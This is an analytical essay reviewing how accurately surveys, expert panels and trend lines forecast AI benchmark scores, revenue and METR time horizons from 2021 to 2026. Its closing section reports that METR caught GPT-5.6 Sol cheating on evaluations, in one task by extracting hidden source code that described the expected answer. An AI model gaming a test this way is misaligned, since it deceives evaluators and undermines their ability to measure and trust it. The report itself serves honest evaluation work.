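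A 95% range should miss only one result in twenty, counting both sides, so two of the three results falling near the early edge suggests the ranges didn't allow enough for fast progress. The ranges came from bootstrapping, which can't allow for a new kind of model. The survey's respondents were less confident. Their median for Cybench was 20 points too low, but 70% of those who gave an 80% range for it included the result.

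### Who the respondents were

Of the survey's respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and about one in seven of all respondents had more than five years of it. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would have extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Epoch AI took these forecasts to cover physical work, but according to Binksmith and colleagues, the question asked only about cognitive tasks, which makes the dates somewhat less extreme.

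Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. Three members of AI Futures Project finished in the top tenth. Jonas Vollmer was 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo was 8th among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. These three chose to appear by name on the leaderboard, so they may not be typical of the organisation. All three did well on Cybench. Each overestimated progress on the benchmark they forecast worst, which was SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for Larsen and Kokotajlo.

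People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but they were not more accurate. Forecasts on the leaderboard are scored from about −6 to 2, and higher is better. On the benchmark questions, the early group averaged −0.014 and the later group averaged 0.059, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

This is unsurprising, because high forecasts helped on Cybench and OSWorld but hurt on SWE-bench Verified. The gains and losses from general optimism about AI progress therefore offset each other.

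AI Futures Project observes that the respondents were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level machines was 2030, which "would naively indicate" that the world is on track for 2030. But people with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning would support their dates too.

### Revenue, public concern and risk ratings

The survey's median forecasts were further off on questions that weren't about benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the latest month's revenue times 12) was $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

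Once again, the error came partly from the starting value. The survey gave a total of $4.7 billion, which used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have brought it from $6.4 billion to about $22 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8 times, so the forecast for growth was also too low.

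Some respondents might have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year, which would be lower. Epoch AI thinks this confusion explains little. Of the 33 people who gave reasons, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, only two clearly meant revenue for the whole year, and the rest were unclear.

Epoch AI called the revenue miss the survey's most striking result and contrasted it with the good forecasts of benchmark scores. The contrast is weaker on a scale that suits growth. Revenue had a pace multiplier of 1.7, measured in logarithms from the corrected starting value. Measured in log-odds, the multiplier was 1.4 for OSWorld and 2.5 for Cybench. Because a benchmark score of 62% can't double as revenue can, the same degree of surprise looks much larger in dollars than in percentage points.

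Public concern is the only quantity that respondents would have predicted better by forecasting no change. Gallup, a polling company, regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In 2024, less than 0.5% named computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was 0.625%. Some respondents expected job losses and worries about AI safety to make the subject prominent. Others may have just picked a small round number.

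The last group of questions was about the danger ratings OpenAI gives its own models. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise by the end of the year.

| Risk | Rise | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
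| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | – |

The average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. The logarithmic score is also slightly worse, at 0.72 against 0.69. These averages cover only three related events, so one different outcome would have greatly changed the comparison.

The ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy rose within about three months of the survey's closing date, well before the end of the year, so 60% and 65% look too cautious. For weapons risks, a model could meet OpenAI's definition of "high" either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many respondents explained why the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. The fault in their forecast is that they paid less attention to the second condition, which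 GPT-5.2 seems to have met.

The respondents' score depended heavily on the organisers' decision to count that question. If the organisers had voided it, as they planned to in May 2025, the average Brier score would have been 0.14, and the respondents would have looked fairly good at forecasting risk ratings.

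## The longer record of extrapolations and expert panels

The 2025 survey's benchmark forecasts were fairly accurate compared with other forecasts from 2021 to 2026. Several of the others missed by much more, and most of those were too low.

### Extrapolating GPT-3's scores

In 2020 OpenAI published scores for eight sizes of its language model GPT-3 on tests in 11 categories, such as translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) used those scores to predict how larger models would score.

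Model size alone was a poor guide because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same, wastefully large amount of text. Finnveden instead used loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. He rescaled the scores so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the maximum. On a multiple-choice test with four options, for example, 55% correct becomes 0.4. He fitted straight lines and S-curves to these scores. He then estimated how large a model each score would require, using published formulas that link loss to model size and training data. He preferred the S-curves as a median guess but thought they were more likely to be too low than too high.

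The first check came in 2022 with PaLM, a much larger model from Google. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden found that PaLM's average score was right on the trend. PaLM was also on trend in common-sense reasoning and reading, above it on SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tests), and below it in question answering and sentence completion.

Finnveden didn't rely much on the average because he had weighted the benchmarks arbitrarily. Two years of improvements in training methods should also have lifted PaLM above a trend based on GPT-3. He later found PaLM 2 and GPT-4 roughly on trend where he could check them, but GPT-4 had results on only four of the benchmarks.

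His curves gave the score for a model of a certain size and amount of training data. To get a date, a forecaster would also have had to predict how soon companies would build such a model.

### Single tasks and averages

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It took three models of increasing size and compared each task's gain from the first model to the second with its gain from the second to the third. If some tasks are easier to improve on than others, tasks with a large first gain should usually have a large second gain too.

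The correlation between the first gain and the second was about zero for DeepMind's Gopher models, both across the individual subjects of MMLU and across BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks. Converting the scores to log-odds made no difference. For PaLM, the first gain explained only 4% of the variation in the second.

Noise is an obvious suspect, but it should make the correlation negative. A lucky score for the middle model makes the first gain look larger and the second look smaller. Suppose that tasks improve at different steady rates, with variance τ², and that luck adds noise with variance σ² to every score. The correlation between the two gains is then

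(τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

This is 1 if there is no noise and −0.5 if there is only noise. It is zero only if the two variances are equal, and the post's author thought they were unlikely to cancel out every time.

One commenter offered an explanation that doesn't depend on coincidence. If a task's S-curve is steep, its score may jump from the level of random guessing to near the maximum between two models and hardly change before or after, so the size of one gain is little help in predicting the next. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that the dozens of tasks amounted to a single comparison, because the same few models produced all the gains.

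Owen's study of 36 model sizes supports these replies. Epoch AI reports that the study's predictions for single tasks beat both chance and a simple average for each task, and it attributes the earlier negative findings to the small number of models. Overall scores were even steadier than scores on single tasks. If luck shifts each of 60 task scores by about 10 points independently, it shifts their average by only about 1.3 points.

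The 2022 argument is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of a single narrow skill, but a weak reason to doubt forecasts of an average. An average can still jump when researchers find a better method, as happened on MATH that year.

### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each of the next four years.

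| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had expected a best score of 52% on MATH in 2025, but models reached about that level three years earlier.

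However, the size of the forecasting error on MATH depended on a single day. Google's Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, already knowing Minerva's result. The best scores turned out to be 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judged Metaculus's crowd forecast the best of several groups' forecasts, slightly ahead of his own. The results were at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither surprised him. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%. Steinhardt had warned that this median looked too low, because he estimated that combining two existing methods would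 already give 74.2%.

He had also listed where he expected the gain on MATH to come from. He could easily imagine a gain of 14 points, and the actual gain was 18 by his count. His list included most of the sources, but he had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were subject-matter experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in general forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four of these questions.

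| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts gave the actual outcomes about 2.8 times as much probability as the superforecasters did (the geometric mean of the four ratios). The superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH partly because they started from an out-of-date score. According to Steinhardt, their first forecasts gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024 because they had missed Minerva's result.

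The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both did no better than persistence or a simple extension of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat persistence, but it didn't beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events or slowly changing quantities, which suit simple algorithms. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to benchmark scores, which can change quickly.

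### The LEAP panel

Since June 2025 the institute has run regular surveys called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of its superforecasters qualified by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US government tournament. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in August and September 2025.

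Only 23% of the experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) gives his LEAP forecast as 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. The best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026.

Part of this miss comes from the change in the test. The 94% is almost certainly a score on the second version, because a perfect score on the first was only about 57%. Todd's 32% on the first version corresponds to about 56% on the second. That reduces his miss from 62 points to 38, which is still very large.

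In its fourth wave, in November and December 2025, LEAP asked for forecasts of scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a growing collection of programming-contest problems. The best model had scored 0% on them when *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the benchmark. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed.

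Superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts on most questions in that wave, but individuals disagreed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. Todd's forecast of 23% for 2026 was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. He puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, even higher than the institute's figure.

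GPT-5.2's 33% is less impressive than it looks because it meant solving 5 problems out of 15, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems, a model that solves 5 could plausibly have a long-run success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

But the question asked for the highest score, and luck helps to set records on a small test. A model that solves 20% of such problems in the long run has a 16% chance of solving at least 5 out of 15. If five equally good models each try a different set, there is a 59% chance that at least one will do so. Forecasters should therefore have predicted a higher score than their estimate of the models' true ability.

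Forecasts about unsolved mathematics seem to have been even further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, but that formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and making new discoveries.

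### Todd's explanation

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of gains in terms of percentage points. He now considers a rise from 2% to 4% the same size as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. The first two rises are indeed close in log-odds, at 0.71 and 0.81, while the third is only 0.20.

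The first reason can account for pace multipliers of about 1.3 to 1.5. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Epoch AI's index of general ability has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as it did before. If a forecaster had expected a pace halfway between the old and new ones, the actual pace would be 1.3 to 1.5 times the forecast. The multiplier for the 2025 survey's OSWorld forecast was 1.4, and the one for Cybench falls from 2.5 to about 1.5 when the starting value is corrected.

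Some misses were too large for this explanation. On FrontierMath, going from o3's 24% to Todd's forecast of 32% is a rise of 0.40 in log-odds, but the best score had already risen by 0.78 before 2026 began. The Hypermind forecast for MATH had a pace multiplier of 3.9, two years before the trend changed.

Thinking in percentage points, as if scores rose in a straight line rather than an S-curve, matters mainly at low scores. This could help explain the LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts, where the best models had solved one problem in 15. It explains less about the FrontierMath forecasts, because a straight line and an S-curve are still close together at a score of 24%.

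Some forecasts were too high, which neither mistake would explain. In February 2025, the median forecast from 15 people on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%. The result was 40.7%, below their lower quartile of 52%. The survey's median for SWE-bench Verified was also too high, and many of its respondents had explicitly reasoned from an S-curve. In both cases, people had recently seen o3 set a much higher score and expected rapid progress to continue. Following Todd's advice to trust the faster trend would probably have made these forecasts worse.

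Todd's review also covers only 18 months, when progress was fast. Over such a period, giving more weight to the fast trend will look right in hindsight. His explanation is most convincing for moderate misses in 2025 and doesn't provide a general correction.

Forecasters could have done better on FrontierMath with the information available at the time. In July 2025, shortly before LEAP's second wave, traders in the Manifold market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* gave about a 57% chance that this would happen by the end of 2026. They considered 2026 the most likely year, at 41%, and AI did reach 80% that year.

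### Trend lines against people

The table compares what people forecast for each benchmark with a straight line extended through two earlier best scores. The lines are drawn in log-odds, except for LiveCodeBench Pro, where the line is drawn in percentage points because the first score is 0%.

| Question | Earlier scores | Trend line | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 6.9%, 50.3% | 95% | Just above 70% (Steinhardt) | 69.6% |
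| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 12.2%, 24.5% | 54% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2%, 24% | Nearly 100% | 40% | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), end of 2026 | 0%, 6.7% | 24% | 14% | At least 33% |
| FrontierMath, September 2026 | 24%, 40.7% | 55% | 32% (Todd, for December) | 94% |

People's forecasts were more accurate than the trend line on the first three questions but less accurate on the last two. The trend line's two largest overestimates came just after a jump in scores. Continuing at even a tenth of the pace of FrontierMath's one-month jump would have given 89% by the end of 2025. Steinhardt and the survey's respondents treated the jumps as partly exceptional.

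The last comparison favours the line, because it uses the score from the end of 2025, which Todd didn't have when he made his forecast. Scores of 24% and 40.7% have log-odds of −1.15 and −0.38, a rise of 0.78 in a year. Another nine months at that rate adds 0.58, which gives log-odds of 0.21, or a score of 55%.

Most of the line's remaining error comes from the faulty problems. Dividing the two scores by the ceiling of 57% raises them to 42% and 71%, and the same calculation then gives 86%, 8 points below the result. Nobody could have made that correction at the end of 2025, because Epoch AI didn't report its audit results until May 2026. But a forecaster could have published a second forecast with a lower ceiling, in case the test had many errors.

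### Newer panels

Superforecasters no longer always expect the slowest progress. LEAP's fifth wave asked when AI would beat the human baseline on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Good Judgment, which runs a forecasting platform and recruits superforecasters, objects to calling its forecasters "bullish" because of these answers. The groups' forecasts fell in the same order in June 2026 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which asked about eight-hour software tasks.

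A forecaster who scores well one year may not score well the next. Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey about 2025, but by mid-2026 she concluded in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that her time-horizon forecast for the year was too conservative, and that one of her mathematics forecasts might have been too. The follow-up survey about 2026 can't have a final ranking yet, because its questions cover the whole year.

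## Forecasting the length of tasks that AI can complete

Cotra's forecast for 2026 concerned METR's time horizon, which rates AI systems by the length of task they can complete. Most benchmark scores stop at 100%, but a time horizon has no fixed maximum because a task can take a person any amount of time. Forecasters can therefore extend a trend in time horizons for years, and AI 2027 used one to date its milestones. In practice, the measure is limited by METR's need for tasks long enough to challenge the best systems.

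### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first used the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), with 170 tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR hires professionals, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

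An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are the two numbers METR fits for each system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR gives similar tasks less weight, so a family of 16 related tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

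The horizon at any other success rate comes from the same curve:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon (h) of about 12 hours and a slope (β) of about 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. Its predicted success rate is 82% on one-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. Because the curve is shallow, small errors in the success rate cause large errors in the horizon. If the true rate on 12-hour tasks were 45% instead of 50%, the 50% horizon would be 8.6 hours.

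Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* copies these estimates from METR's data file:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min |
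| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h |

Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, so forecasters have to specify which horizon they are predicting.

A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, as a freelancer might be, so someone who already knows the code would often be faster.

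### The old trend and the new one

If horizons double at a steady rate, their logarithm rises in a straight line:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time in months)

METR originally found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, re-estimated the trend using an expanded set of 228 tasks.

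| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely reflects the new tasks, because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. For later models, the new tasks made growth look faster, because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. Some of the faster growth in the third column therefore comes from a change in the test.

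Forecasts even one year ahead depend heavily on the choice of trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. By the end of 2026, the horizon would be 18 hours if it doubled every seven months, 48 hours if it doubled every four months, and about 110 hours if it kept growing at the rate since 2024.

Rounding the doubling times also changes the forecasts. METR describes 196 days as seven months, but it is closer to six and a half, and using the exact figure gives 20 hours instead of 18. Using 131 days instead of four months gives 41 hours instead of 48. METR's later estimate for models since 2023 is 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. Over thirteen months, that interval gives a range of 28 to 70 hours, before allowing for uncertainty about the starting value.

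### Forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that she raised this to 24 in case the recent faster growth was real.

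Her median was close to the 26 hours or so given by the best evidence then available, the trend since 2023 on the original tasks. Two weeks after her forecast, METR published version 1.1, whose trend for the same period soon became its main estimate of recent progress. That trend gives 41 hours, just above her 80th percentile, so she had given only about a one-in-five chance to a value that high or higher.

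Then METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra had forecast growth from 5 to 24 hours over thirteen months, which is 2.26 doublings. Growth from 5 to 12 hours is 1.26 doublings, so more than half of the forecast growth had apparently happened in less than a fifth of the time, a pace multiplier of about 2.9. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. The multiplier would be 0.2 at the low end of its 95% interval and 8.3 at the high end.

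In March, Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. She gave more weight to results on individual tasks than to the 12-hour figure, which she didn't take literally. The test had 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a compiler. She now guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 by the end of the year requires doubling about every three and a half months.

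According to Todd, most members of the LEAP panel expected the 80% horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours in April, about eight months early, though its 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours.

The panel's forecast looks like an extension of the old trend. Thirteen months of growth from Opus 4.5's 49 minutes would give 3.0 hours if task length doubles every seven months, and 7.8 hours if it doubles every four. Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, which fits his account of choosing numbers between the two trends.

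Todd considers his forecast on track, but it may also be too low. Assuming the horizon was 3.1 hours in April, it would reach only 6 hours by December if growth slowed to a doubling about every eight months. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 12 hours, which is above his range.

### An S-curve fitted to the same data

Growth in time horizons must slow at some point. In early 2026, University of Pennsylvania researchers Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the slowdown might already have begun. They fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and also estimated the curve's ceiling from the data.

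The S-curve fitted by Ge and colleagues has its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve, but put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues' curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as in METR's tables, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

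The comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. On the original tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. A curve that gives half the right value for both models makes equal errors in logarithms. In minutes, it is off by 2.7 for GPT-4 and 86.5 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the squared errors are about 7 and about 7,500.

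A fit to raw times therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. Record horizons in 2025 included 56 minutes in February, 94 in April, 138 in August and 173 in November. These records rose in a roughly straight line, which looks like the middle of an S-curve. A fit to the logarithms of the times also has to match the earlier years, when horizons grew from seconds to minutes and the growth looked exponential.

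Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty is proportional to the horizon. The 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 81 to 411 minutes, so a curve that passes within about 5 minutes of most estimates is fitting noise. As with benchmark scores, small changes in the data greatly change the fitted ceiling.

Some of the slowdown remains on a logarithmic scale, where the rise from 94 to 173 minutes between April and November 2025 is still slow, equivalent to a doubling about every eight months. But the data were already out of date, because the paper, dated 4 February 2026, doesn't include the estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that METR had published on 19 December 2025.

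An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, here 6 June 2025. Interpolating between the April and August records gives a task length of about 114 minutes on that date, so the implied ceiling is a little under four hours. Opus 4.5 was already above that. METR added Opus 4.6, now estimated at 12 hours, sixteen days after the date on the paper, and added Mythos Preview, at 17.4 hours, in May.

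These later estimates come from version 1.1, in which GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer than before. The same adjustment would raise the implied ceiling to about 6 hours, which is close to the estimates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and inside the interval for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview is the clearest evidence against the curve, because its whole interval lies above 8 hours.

Ge and colleagues said their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast" and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They acknowledged that their comparison of errors was unfair because the curves had different numbers of parameters and were fitted to minimise different errors.

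They also proposed a second model, in which a system's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by the benefit of reasoning:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants, and the base and reasoning terms each follow their own S-curve. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The paper proves that a product of S-curves that start one after another can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. METR's trend could therefore reflect a series of breakthroughs whose gains each level off. If so, forecasters need to predict whether another breakthrough will arrive before gains from the latest one level off.

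This second model is harder to rule out because its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from the first half of the year could hardly distinguish the two. Both projections were probably too low, though. A horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025 that doubles every 196 days reaches only about 6.4 hours by July 2026, well below the April estimate for Mythos Preview.

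### How long a trend can be expected to last

Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, used the first S-curve as his main example of a common mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out that exponential growth must end eventually, but not necessarily when somebody analyses it. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for growth in solar power. Both trends continued for years.

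Alexander argues that people should try to understand what drives a trend. If they can't, they should expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already, a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law. In one version of the rule, a trend that is T years old has this chance of ending within the next x years:

x / (T + x)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so T is seven years. This gives a 2/9 (22%) chance that the trend ends within two years, and a median of seven more years before it ends.

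The chance that the trend will end depends on which trend one means. The faster growth since 2024 was about two years old in early 2026, so the same formula gives a 50% chance that it would end within another two years. A return to the seven-month doubling time would end the faster trend but not the longer one. That possibility matters more for forecasts of the next year or two, because the two rates give such different results.

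The rule also assumes that people look at a trend at a random point in its life. But people are more likely to write about AI progress when it has been unusually fast, and unusually fast growth often slows. His examples are also selective, since he chose cases in which people predicted a slowdown too early. A fair test would also count trends that people wrongly expected to continue. His essay includes one trend that ended, the airspeed record, but he doesn't estimate how common such cases are.

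His argument is a good reason to reject an S-curve supported only by a close fit to recent data. But it doesn't show that the fast rate will last, and Ge and colleagues did offer a reason for a slowdown: reasoning was a new technique whose early gains might run out.

### Where the measurements run out

By the spring of 2026, the best systems were close to the limit of what METR's test could measure. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR reported Mythos Preview's horizon as at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

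When there are few long tasks, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the statistical method. METR (2026) examined this in a March note, using Opus 4.6 as the main example.

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 h |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 h |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 h |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7.6 h |

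In the second row, better results on easy tasks strangely produce a shorter 50% horizon. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks, where there is little data to constrain it. Without those failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.

Most of the drop in the third row comes from the five public RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

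The last row is the least certain. METR found that about 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be partly overestimates, which makes the best systems' horizons too long. For Opus 4.6, METR couldn't rule out any correction from 0% to 60%.

METR had also made a mistake in its calculations. A term it added to stabilise the fit made the curves too shallow, and removing it in March 2026 cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. A forecast of 14 hours would have gone from about 3% too low to 17% too high without any new test of the model.

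Doubling times are more robust than horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the rate of growth would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

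Doubling the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line to relate task difficulty to the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

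This could explain part of the faster growth since 2023, because GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes and later models' horizons rose through that easy range. But growth stayed fast afterwards. The horizon doubled about every 3.3 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (one hour, February 2025) and Mythos Preview (17.4 hours, April 2026). Even at the low end of Mythos Preview's interval, the doubling time is about 4.4 months.

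### When a system cheats

In June 2026, an estimate of the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended more on a scoring rule than on the curve. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

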